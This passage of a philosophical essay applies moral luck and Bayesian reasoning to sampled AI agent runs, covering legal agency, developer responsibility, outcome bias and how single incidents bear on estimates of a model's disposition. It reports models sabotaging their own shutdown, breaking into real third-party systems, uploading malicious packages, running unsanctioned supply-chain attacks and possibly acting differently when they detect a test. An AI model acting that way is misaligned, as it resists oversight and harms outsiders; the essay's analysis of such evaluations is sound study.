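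The question and the deletion probably came from the same persona, since a helpful assistant can make a hasty assumption about a backup. Showing that the personas differed would take broader evidence. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes a folder. When they then asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. An engineer could try a similar check by restoring both server runs and asking unrelated questions. If the deleting run's answers were no worse than the other's, the draw had changed the act but not the character, as when a careful person has a careless day. If they were worse, the draw had also affected the character, and the luck would again look constitutive.

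Even a shared character may not amount to a single agent. Beckmann and Butlin set out two views without choosing between them. On the model-persona view, every run in which the model has the assistant persona belongs to one mind, so the two server runs share a record again. On the instance-persona view, each stretch of conversation with that persona is a separate mind, however similar the stretches are. *This Is So Claude!* points out that both views require personas to have fairly sharp boundaries. The evidence for such boundaries is only partial, and the study of 275 roles covers just three open models. The subtitle of *This Is So Claude!* suggests a more modest position, "the recognition of AI character without reidentification". An administrator could notice the same cautious manner in two runs without claiming that they came from one individual.

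### Counting agents for the law

Courts have to decide cases even while philosophers disagree about these questions. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty for courts with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI agent improve the internet connection, and the agent launches seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can say which AI system chose that route or how many agents there were.

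The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action of an AI system to a human who is answerable for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can act on the units themselves. Arbel and colleagues reject the view of some legal scholars that the law only needs to divide responsibility among people. They argue by analogy that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could reach only Wal-Mart, because the employee knows his own plans and can most easily stop himself.

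They argue that the units being judged have to be defined by shared goals, and explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does wrong, people blame Anna. This does nothing to restrain Betty if she doesn't care about Anna. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and the law has to treat the two as one agent.

By this test the server runs look like one agent. They had the same instructions and, as far as their text shows, both aimed to free disk space. They did not share a plan to delete the folder, but people often pursue the same goal by a good method one day and a bad one the next. Whether separate runs of a model generally share goals is much less clear. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts.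 Models that already sabotaged their shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. This is weak evidence, since the new wording may have changed the results for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Arbel and colleagues would avoid much of the problem by creating a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since otherwise they might lose the company's money, and badly organised companies would fail. Two runs that acted under one certificate would share a record, whichever model produced them. The scheme does not tell us who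 is really acting, and it works only if the incentives work as the article predicts. But a shared record could capture behaviour that counting each run separately would split up, such as the reuse of accounts between runs in the July incident.

### Two developers with the same model

If Keshet is right that responsibility stays with people and institutions, the developer matters more than any of these units. If two companies release the same model after the same tests and only one release leads to disaster, they are much more like Nagel's drivers than the two runs are, because the companies are separate agents that behaved identically.

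How much luck separates them depends on how widely customers use the model. If a disaster has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, all *N* runs pass without one with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

where the approximation holds when *p* is small. The table uses a rate of one in ten million and assumes that both companies' customers make the same number of runs.

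| Runs per company | Expected disasters per company | Chance that a company sees at least one | Chance that exactly one of the two companies does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 17% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 47% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% | 0.009% |

At a million runs each, there is about a one in six chance that only one of two identical companies has any disasters on its record. This is most likely when the expected number of disasters is about one each. At 100 million runs each, both companies will almost certainly have had disasters, usually between 4 and 17, and their records will differ only in the exact number. So wide use takes much of the luck out of a developer's record. If one company's customers make a hundred times as many runs as the other's, its worse record is mostly a result of its size, from which it also profits.

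If *p* varies between customers, the sum of the individual probabilities replaces *Np* in the approximation, and the conclusion still holds as long as the runs are independent.

Luck matters again when the runs are not independent. Suppose the 100 million runs fall into 100 groups of a million, and the runs in a group either all fail or all succeed, perhaps because one software update can switch off a safeguard for all of them. Each group has a one in ten million chance of failing. The expected number of disasters is still ten, but the company now has only about a one in 100,000 chance of seeing any, and if it does, it sees a million at once. Two identical companies could then have very different records, almost entirely because of luck.

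Luck still matters for the worst events, even when a company has many customers. If one disaster in a thousand kills a large number of people, such events occur on average once in ten billion runs, and a company with 100 million runs has about a 1% chance of causing one. Luck would have little effect on the rest of its record but would almost entirely determine whether it caused a catastrophe. People are likely to judge the company mostly by the catastrophe if one occurs.

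A larger *N* also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it did not expect harm. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that people bear at least partial responsibility for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended. If a company expects 100 million runs and knows that about one in ten million goes wrong, it can foresee about ten failures, though not which runs will fail. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades culpability using four levels from American criminal law, which are, from most to least culpable, purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Wide use appears to move the company up from recklessness, which involves taking a risk, to knowledge, because some harm is practically certain.

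That alone doesn't settle the matter, because a car maker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and we don't call every car maker a killer. Blame depends on whether the benefits justify the risk and whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce it. An AI developer may not know how often disasters will happen, since ten thousand test runs would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing one this rare. But it should know that its tests are too small to rule one out, so it can hardly claim ignorance of the possibility.

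### Too few people to hold responsible, or too many

Some philosophers worry that AI creates responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and nobody is morally responsible. They usually argue that responsibility requires control and foresight, and that nobody can control or foresee a complex AI system's behavior well enough. Random sampling seems to widen the gap, because neither the administrator who asked for more disk space nor the developer controlled the draw that led to the deletion.

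*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) replies that such gaps are often only apparent, because autonomous agents act in collaboration with people, who share responsibility for the results. It notes that Google accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* goes further, claiming that when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal a human set, this deepens the human's responsibility for setting that goal. "Deepens" seems too strong. A company whose request for disk space led to a deletion once in ten million runs is surely no more culpable than one that ordered the deletion, and the article itself ranks purpose above every other state of mind. It is more plausible that surprise alone does not excuse the company.

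Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify oneself to those affected. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His model is a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver cannot simply call it bad luck and walk away. If the parents ask him what happened, he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

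Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach but could not still has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. Likewise, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed still has reason to do what he can, which includes answering to the family.

Several people can be answerable for the same harm involving an AI system. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software for a self-driving car sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, so both Carol and Dan are answerable. Kiener rejects the idea that people divide responsibility like a pie, with each person getting a smaller share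 when more are involved. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, but it does not remove it.

Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users may therefore all be answerable for one accident. Kiener concedes that this creates a dilemma, since questioning everyone is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary. Critics may add that people want someone to blame, and a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. Kiener replies that a fair practice of answering might leave no further need for blame unless the inquiry finds fault. That probably underestimates how much victims' families would still want someone to blame, but it requires an inquiry before any judgement of fault, which seems right for a system whose behaviour varies by chance.

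On Kiener's view, luck still plays a large part in who has to answer for a harm. Of two identical developers, only the one whose model caused a disaster owes anyone an explanation for it. In another of his examples, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, but Carol's backup system has a fault that would have done the same a moment later. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did not cause anything. This is easier to accept than blaming Dan more than Carol, since having to explain is a lighter burden than being blamed. But anyone who wants to prevent the next crash needs to hear from Carol too. If her software runs in a million cars, it will probably cause a crash eventually, and she will then be answerable for it.

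Scale may also help with Kiener's dilemma. He allows that those with a higher degree of responsibility may be the right people to approach first. In the example with 100 million runs, ten customers may each have contributed to a different disaster, while the developer contributed to all ten, so it would not be arbitrary to ask the developer first.

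## What a single outcome shows about a model

A developer who has to answer for a deleted folder needs to know how much the deletion shows about the model. Some philosophers think a similar question lies behind the puzzle of the two drivers, because they hold that outcomes matter to moral judgment only as evidence about the agent. Andrew Latus named this the epistemic argument, and Norvin Richards, Brian Rosebury and Judith Jarvis Thomson have defended versions of it. On this view, we can't see how little a driver cared about other people's safety, so we go by what happened. The unlucky driver gets more blame because we have better grounds for thinking badly of him. If we knew that both drivers had been equally reckless, we would have no reason to blame them differently, and the case would not threaten the Control Principle.

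The argument works well for a driver nobody was watching. Suppose half of all drunk drivers go slowly and kill someone on one trip in 10,000, while the other half speed and kill someone on one trip in 1,000. If all we know about a drunk driver is that he killed someone, there is a 91% chance he was speeding. If all we know is that he got home safely, the chance is still almost exactly 50%. It is reasonable to think worse of the driver who killed someone, even though chance played a large part in the difference between the two outcomes.

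The argument works less well for people who judge themselves. Nagel's parent on the stairs already knows how careless it was to leave the baby in the bath, yet she expects to blame herself far more if she finds that the baby has drowned. Being surer that someone deserves blame is also different from thinking he deserves more. Defenders can reply that people who read about the two drivers never quite believe that they were equally reckless. This is hard to settle with drivers, because nobody can measure their recklessness precisely. Researchers can measure a model's disposition by resampling, so they can calculate how much an outcome should change an observer's opinion.

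### How far one run should move an estimate

Suppose the engineer doesn't know her model's deletion rate *p*. Her expected value for it is *m*, and *σ²* is the variance, which is larger the less certain she is. Before the next run, her probability that it will end in a deletion is *m*. If it does, Bayes' theorem requires her to give more weight to each possible rate in proportion to how probable it made the deletion. Her new expected rate is then

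$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Suppose an engineer is unsure how often her model deletes a folder, and her probability distribution over the deletion rate has mean *m* and variance *σ²*. After a run with a deletion, the rate she should expect is *m* + *σ²*/*m*. After a run without one, it is *m* − *σ²*/(1 − *m*). If she already knows the rate, *σ²* is zero and neither result changes her estimate. An engineer who knows that her model deletes the folder in 12% of runs therefore has no reason to think worse of it after a deletion than before, as the epistemic argument predicts for someone who knows the agent fully.

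Statisticians often represent partial knowledge of a rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new run adds 1 to *a* if it is bad or 1 to *b* if it is clean. The engineer might start with Beta(1, 99), which gives an expected rate of 1%, a 63% chance that the true rate is below 1%, and a 0.6% chance that it is above 5%.

After one bad run, her distribution is Beta(2, 99), so the expected rate rises to 2/101, or about 2%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% rises to 3.7%. One clean run would have lowered the expected rate only to 1/101, or 0.99%. After the bad run, she needs 99 clean runs in a row to get back to 1%. This asymmetry is correct, though it may look like prejudice against the model, because she already expected a clean run 99 times out of 100 and so learns little from seeing one.

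Now suppose she runs the model 1,000 more times and sees ten bad runs. Her distribution is Beta(12, 1089), with a mean of 1.09%. Another bad run would raise the mean to 1.18%. The deletion would be the same as the first one and the client just as upset, but the engineer would learn about a tenth as much from it.

The expected rate alone does not determine how much a run should change her opinion. Engineers who all start at 1% should react very differently, depending on how sure they are:

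| Starting belief | Expected rate after one bad run | Expected rate after one clean run |
|---|---|---|
| One model in 100 always does it, the rest never do | 100% | 0% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9), a rough guess | 10% | 0.91% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1.98% | 0.99% |
| Beta(10, 990), a well-tested model | 1.10% | 0.999% |
| The rate is exactly 1% | 1% | 1% |

An engineer who calls the model reckless after one deletion is reasoning as if the top row were true. That would be sensible for an ordinary program, which either has the bug or doesn't. For a model that samples, something like the middle rows is usually more accurate. Two people can also reasonably react differently to the same run. A client new to the model might start from a rough guess, while a developer with thousands of test runs is near the bottom row.

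Evaluators can use the same reasoning to decide where to add runs. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which continues running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

An estimate of how often a model produces bad runs applies only to the setup that was tested, so even a well-tested model can surprise its developer. If the model with an expected rate of 1.09% produced three bad runs in a row, the engineer should not attribute them to bad luck, since that would happen by chance in only about one in 770,000 such sequences. It is much more likely that the provider changed the weights or that something in the prompt is different, so the runs are evidence about whether the old estimate still applies.

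Labelling errors weaken the evidence further. If 1% of runs are bad, and the labelling software catches them all but also flags 2% of the clean ones, a thousand runs will produce about ten correct flags and twenty false ones. A single flagged run has only a one in three chance of being bad, so someone should read it before anyone draws conclusions about the model from it.

Good behaviour in a single run can also mislead. In one incident Anthropic investigated, an internal research model broke into real third-party systems during a security exercise, then stopped the attack when it concluded in its reasoning that the systems were real. Anyone who read only that transcript would probably have given the model credit for stopping. But when Anthropic resampled the run, the attack continued on most of the other trajectories, and the company thinks the stop may have been "a lucky outcome". This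 is roughly the reverse of the drunk driver's case, because chance made the model's conduct look better than its disposition.

### Telling two models apart

People often need to work out which of two models they are dealing with, or which one to trust. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports rates they can use to do this. After the July incident, the researchers, most of them at AISI, built a simulated test of similar behaviour. An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult security exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet appears to be reachable by accident. Other language models made up the results of every command, so the agent could not reach any real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's filters against cyber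 misuse switched off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to put malicious code into an outsider's open-source project in 29.2% of agent runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, although it faced fewer scenarios.

Suppose someone gives the engineer an unlabelled transcript from this test that is equally likely to come from Astra or Sol. If it contains the attack, the chance that it came from Astra is

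$$\frac{0.292}{0.292+0.063} = 82\%$$

If the transcript shows no attack, the chance that it came from Astra is 0.708/(0.708 + 0.937), or 43%. One attack is therefore fairly strong evidence for Astra, while one clean run is weak evidence for Sol. It takes six clean runs to outweigh one attack. The starting odds also matter: if only one transcript in ten came from Astra, an attack would raise the chance that it was Astra to 34%, and Sol would still be the better guess.

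Two other pairs of rates show how much the evidence from a single outcome depends on the rates being compared. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an earlier set of AISI tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. Anthropic's simulated replication of its incident with Mythos 5 produced a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

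The last column of the table estimates how many runs an observer needs before the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the right model. If the runs come from the first model, each one raises the logarithm of the odds in that model's favour by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' rates, the measure that the blackmail study applied to sentences. The estimate is the logarithm of 20 divided by this divergence.

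| Pair and rates | First model's probability after one bad run | First model's probability after one clean run | Runs needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (29.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (6.3%) | 82% | 43% | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%) | 62% | 49% | about 220 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (80%) and a newer Claude model (30%) | 73% | 22% | about 6 |

In the middle row, a single run is nearly useless. An engineer who rejected Sol after seeing it cheat once would be acting on odds of about 62 to 38, and she would need a couple of hundred runs to be confident. In the bottom row, a clean run is better evidence than a bad one, because Mythos 5 seldom produced a clean run. Good behaviour can therefore be informative too. The less likely an outcome is under one of the models, the more it counts against that model.

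All these calculations assume that the rates apply to the run in question, but the rates for Astra and Sol are hard to generalise to ordinary use. The pipeline generated scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour, and the researchers knew from early testing that ten of them did so especially often. Some runs also used up their budget early, often because the agent could not solve the simulated CAPTCHAs when creating an account, so the rates would probably have been higher in longer runs. Souly and colleagues think that Astra may also have behaved differently in some runs because it noticed that its environment was simulated.

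Small changes to the instructions also matter. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often shown the behaviour and added one line, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An attack despite that line is rarer than one without it. It is also different evidence about the model, because it shows that an explicit prohibition does not reliably prevent the behaviour.

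The ranking of the two models can even reverse from one test to another. In the launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A transcript of an agent overstepping in that test would almost certainly be Sol's, whereas a supply-chain attack in AISI's test is more likely to be Astra's. The tests measure different things, so both results may be right. But an engineer who found a transcript of an agent overstepping its instructions, and didn't know which setup it came from, would have no good way to decide which model to suspect.

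A measured failure rate of 0% means only that a limited sample contained no bad runs. If *n* independent runs are all clean, the highest failure rate that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate a million customer runs would produce about 30,000 failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised a few days after publication, makes the general point that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

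### What the harm adds once the act is known

So far, a bad run has meant a bad act, such as issuing the command that deletes the folder. People usually hear about the harm first, though, and they react to it. Whether the harm is further evidence about the model depends on how it came about. Let *θ* stand for the model's disposition, *A* for the sampled act and *C* for the consequence. If the disposition affects the consequence only through the act, then

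$$P(A, C \mid \theta) = P(A \mid \theta)\,P(C \mid A)$$

When an observer compares two possible dispositions, the probability of the consequence given the act, *P*(*C* | *A*), is the same for both and cancels out. So once she has seen the act, the consequence gives her no further reason to favour either disposition.

In the server example, suppose the model is equally likely to be a careful one that deletes the folder in 2% of runs or a careless one that deletes it in 20%. Half of all clients have a backup, and a client loses records only if the model deletes the folder and the client has no backup.

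| What the engineer learns | Chance that the model is the careless one |
|---|---|
| The model deleted the folder and the records are gone | 91% |
| The model deleted the folder but a backup saved the records | 91% |
| The model did not delete the folder | 45% |
| The client lost no records (she has not seen the log) | 48% |

The deletion that a backup made harmless is as bad a sign about the model as the one that ruined the client. Organisations that investigate only harmful deletions ignore the evidence from the harmless ones. An absence of complaints is less reassuring than it may seem, because the bottom row includes cases in which the model deleted the folder without consequences.

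The same reasoning applies to the real incidents. In July, the maintainer of the software project refused the malicious change that Mythos 5 submitted. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the same model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems installed it. That number depended on who happened to download the package. If nobody had, the upload would have been just as strong a sign of what Mythos 5 is inclined to do.

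There are several exceptions, most of which arise because the observer has not seen the whole act. Sometimes people learn of the act only through the harm it causes. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach in July 2026, and OpenAI only later confirmed that the intruders were agents from one of its own security evaluations, according to Help Net Security. Without the breach, there might have been no investigation. Even a company that searches its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan left out a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January.

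A consequence can also correct a mistaken view of the act. A programmer may read a model's code, find nothing wrong and install it. If it fails a week later, she learns from the failure that the code already contained a mistake when she read it. This is probably the most common exception in everyday use, because few users can judge code or medical advice by reading it, so they have to rely partly on results.

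Harm can still be evidence about a model if the act is described too coarsely. For example, one model might check for a backup and delete a folder only if it finds one, while another deletes the folder without checking. If an observer records only "deleted" for both, harm helps her distinguish them, because the careful model almost never causes any. If she records the whole run, including the check, the harm adds no further information.

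Finally, a consequence may give the model an opportunity for further acts. After the 15 systems had installed the package, Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. That was a new sampled act and further evidence about the model, but it was possible only because someone had installed the package. If nobody had, the run would have contained less evidence of the same model's recklessness. This is circumstantial luck, and it limits how much an observer can conclude from a run that ended early for external reasons.

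### Why publicised incidents are a poor sample

The calculations above treat a run as a random draw from the model's behaviour, but the runs people read about in the news were chosen because they went wrong.

Suppose model A misbehaves in one run in 10,000 and model B in one run in a million. An engineer is testing a model that is equally likely to be A or B. If the engineer picks a single run at random and it is bad, the odds are 100 to 1 that the model is A. Now suppose customers make ten million runs with each model, and newspapers report on any model that misbehaves at least once. A will have about 1,000 bad runs and B about ten, so both will almost certainly make the news. A reader who starts with even odds and learns only that the model has had an incident should still put the chance that it is A at almost exactly 50%. The number of incidents would distinguish the models only if the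 reader also knew the number of runs, and outsiders seldom do.

Anthropic's investigation shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It found four incidents involving seven runs, four of which were Claude Opus 4.7 attacking the same target. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, so the rate was about one run in 69 million. But most of those transcripts came from settings where the model had little opportunity for this behaviour. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and it found six of the seven runs, or one in about 23,500. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, the rate for Mythos 5 was roughly 80%. Each figure is the rate for a different range of setups, and none is the true rate of the behaviour in general. News stories about the incidents normally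 mention none of these rates.

Counting actions instead of runs can also mislead. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found in July came from ten runs, and an agent that has created one false identity is far more likely to create another. Treating the actions as 19 independent bad outcomes would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence against the models. Even the ten runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

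People are also more likely to notice and report bad acts that did harm. If half of all deletions destroy records, and clients report every one of those but only 5% of the harmless ones, 95% of reported deletions will have destroyed records. Readers will then think that deletions almost always destroy records, when only half do. They will also underestimate how often the model deletes folders, because nearly half of all deletions go unreported. Companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will have a worse public record than an otherwise identical developer that never searches, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how honest the developer is.

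An incident still shows researchers where to look. It proves that the rate is above zero in at least one setup, which they can then recreate to measure the rate properly. Souly and colleagues designed their test this way, drawing on the incidents of the summer. The method can't find kinds of misbehaviour that have never occurred, and AISI regards finding them as an urgent open problem.

### How people react to outcomes

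People who judge by outcomes in daily life could be following the epistemic argument without knowing it. Psychologists have tested whether people use outcomes as sensibly as the argument requires.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students short accounts of other people's decisions under uncertainty. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died, and they rated the quality of the decision. Across five experiments with medical decisions and gambles, students rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. Most of the students who were asked said that outcomes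 should not count.

The students had all the information the doctor had, including the risk, so they should have learned almost nothing about his judgment from the death. In the formula above, *σ²* was close to zero, yet their ratings still changed. A defender of the epistemic argument could say that some students doubted the 8% figure or assumed that a good doctor would have noticed a warning sign. This is possible, but if they were deliberately using outcomes as evidence, it would be strange for them to deny that outcomes matter.

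In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that when the same participants read about a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, the vast majority rated the two as equally blameworthy and their actions as equally wrong. Judgments about punishment depended more on the outcome. When different participants read each story on its own, the outcome affected every type of judgment, including blame. Kneer and Machery attributed this to people who read the version with the bad outcome thinking that harm had been more likely from the start, and therefore that the agent had been more negligent.

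This fits the epistemic argument fairly well. People who see one case seem to use the outcome as a clue to how risky the conduct was, which is reasonable if the story leaves the risk open, and they stop doing so when the comparison makes it obvious that the conduct was the same. This is harder to reconcile with Nagel's view that the difference in blame is a stable part of morality that survives reflection, though it doesn't prove him wrong, because most people could be mistaken after reflection too. An engineer with one transcript is like the participants who read a single story. If she resamples the run and compares the transcript in which the model asks the administrator a question with the one in which it makes the deletion, she is like those who read both stories, and she is less likely to judge the model bad because of one unlucky sample.

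People may judge machines differently, however. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and did not answer too quickly. Each person read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracted company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the versions, a dry season led to severe pollution and many people fell ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. About 43 people read each version and rated wrongness and blame on scales from 1 to 7.

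Knowledge affected blame most. It accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and its effect was similar for all three types of agent. The weather had no significant effect on blame overall, but it tended to push blame in opposite directions for different agents. When Jarvis did not know about the pollution, readers blamed the employee and the company more if people fell ill, but they blamed the robot less. Stuart and Kneer call the robot result the inverse outcome effect.

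The evidence for a real reversal is thin. In the versions where the robot knew about the pollution, the difference between harm and no harm had a p-value of 0.047, so a difference at least as large would appear in about one experiment in twenty-one if the outcome had no effect. Where the robot did not know, the p-value was 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study included many comparisons, and one of them could easily have come out near 0.05 by chance. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that outcomes affect blame for robots differently from blame for people and companies, with a p-value below 0.001, though the effect was small. All the results also come from a single story about a robot that people in 2021 had to imagine.

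Stuart and Kneer suggest three explanations. After a disaster, people may want to find a human who is responsible, and so blame the robot less. They may use blame to teach, correcting the robot after a near miss but blaming the people behind it once someone has been hurt. Or they may use blame to deter others, and blaming one robot would not deter other robots. All three explanations assume that participants had other people in mind when rating the robot. Participants were not asked how much they blamed the farming company or the robot's maker, so the experiment cannot show whether they shifted the blame to anyone else.

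If the ratings express what people think of the agent, the evidence doesn't justify the effect in either direction. The participants already knew what Jarvis had done and whether Jarvis had known about the pollution, and the rain had nothing to do with either. Inferring from the dry season that severe pollution had been likely all along, as in Kneer and Machery's explanation, would lead people to blame the robot more after harm, not less. Stuart and Kneer also warn that if people give an AI system feedback in the form of blame, and blame it less after a disaster than after a near miss, training on that feedback could gradually make the system more willing to take harmful risks.

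## Whether a worse outcome deserves more blame

If an engineer has already measured how often her model deletes the folder, the epistemic argument gives no reason to blame anyone more for a run in which the model deleted it than for one in which the model asked a question. People may still want to blame someone more, and some philosophers think they would be right. To examine this view, we can assume, contrary to Keshet, that people can properly blame a model, or at least the company responsible for it.

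Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have run the same tests on the same model, and both know that it deletes the old folder in 12% of runs. Each gives the model the same instructions on a server with the same files, where the folder holds the only copy of a client's records. In Alder's run, the model ends by asking the administrator a question. In Birch's run, it deletes the folder, and the client loses the records.

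Blaming the companies differs from blaming the runs because chance enters at a different point for each. Alder and Birch had finished testing and installing the model before the program drew any tokens, so for Birch the deletion is resultant luck, like the child on the pavement. For Birch's run, the random draws also produced the plan to delete, so they are closer to the present luck in Mele's story of Bob.

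### The argument for equal judgment

1. The two runs differ only because of the random draw.
2. Nobody controlled the draw.
3. We should not judge two agents differently if they differ only because of things they did not control.
4. So we should not judge Birch, or its run, more harshly than Alder or its run.

The premise that only the draw separates the runs means that the draw caused every difference between them, which is true here by construction. The runs do differ in more than a random number, since only one contains reasoning that led to a deletion, but that reasoning also came from the draw.

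Nobody controlled the draw, but either company could have changed the odds by lowering the temperature or making the software ask for confirmation before any deletion. Because they made the same choices, this is a reason to blame both, but not to blame one more than the other. The case of the run is less clear. Kane would say that an undetermined act is not a fluke if the agent's own efforts and intentions caused it, and the weights did give "delete" a substantial probability. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such an act still depends on factors beyond the agent's control, which is all the argument assumes.

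Most of the dispute is over the third premise, the corollary of the Control Principle. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, argues that the corollary does not follow from the principle. He discusses two assassins from Zimmerman's work. George shoots and kills his target, while Georg, who is just like him, cannot shoot because a truck blocks his view. Under the Control Principle, we can judge a person for something only if it depended on factors under his control. George's killing meets this condition, since he could have held his fire. Georg killed nobody, so we can judge him only for his plans and preparations. We can accept the principle and still blame George more, because each man controlled what he did and they did different things.

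By the same reasoning, we could blame Birch for a deletion that it could have prevented, while there is no deletion to blame Alder for. Alder would deserve no credit for its luck, but it would be to blame for less. The reasoning fits George better than Birch, because George decided whether to fire, whereas Birch decided only how likely a deletion was. The principle allows judgment only "to the extent" that something depends on factors under our control, and one could take this to limit Birch's blame for the deletion. Hanna offers the argument mainly as a defence of circumstantial luck. He is less confident about resultant luck, though he suspects that we must accept or reject the different kinds together.

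People may still find the corollary attractive because unequal blame seems unfair. Hanna rejects several versions of this complaint. A rule that judges people by what they freely do applies equally to everyone. It is not obvious that anyone distributes culpability and could distribute it more evenly. Nor is it obviously unfair that one person comes across a drowning baby and has a chance to be a hero while another never does. Fairness probably matters even less for the runs, since it is doubtful that a finished run can suffer an injustice. It matters more for Alder and Birch, which employ people and compete for the same clients.

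Someone who accepts the argument must still decide whether to judge both cases as harshly as a deletion or as mildly as a question. Hanna shows that the milder option would extend to almost anything a person does, because we can imagine a counterpart whom luck kept from doing it. If we had to judge everyone as mildly as their luckiest counterpart, nobody would be responsible for anything they did. Philosophers who want to judge both agents equally and still blame them have to find something about the lucky agent that makes him as bad as the unlucky one.

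### Equal blame for unequal results

The question is fairly easy when luck affects only the result. In Zimmerman's other version of the story, both assassins shoot, but a bird intercepts Georg's bullet. Swenson (2019), in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, defends Zimmerman's solution, which separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy they are). George is responsible for a death and Georg is not, but they are equally blameworthy because they made the same attempt.

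Swenson argues that George can be to blame for an extra event without deserving extra blame, because a person deserves a total amount of blame for a whole course of action, and others can divide it up in various ways. If each assassin deserves ten units, we could assign all ten of George's to the killing, or some to the attempt and the rest to the killing. We would have to assign all of Georg's ten to the attempt and the decision behind it. On this view, Alder and Birch are equally blameworthy for installing a model that they knew would delete the folder in about one run in eight, but only Birch is to blame for the loss of the records.

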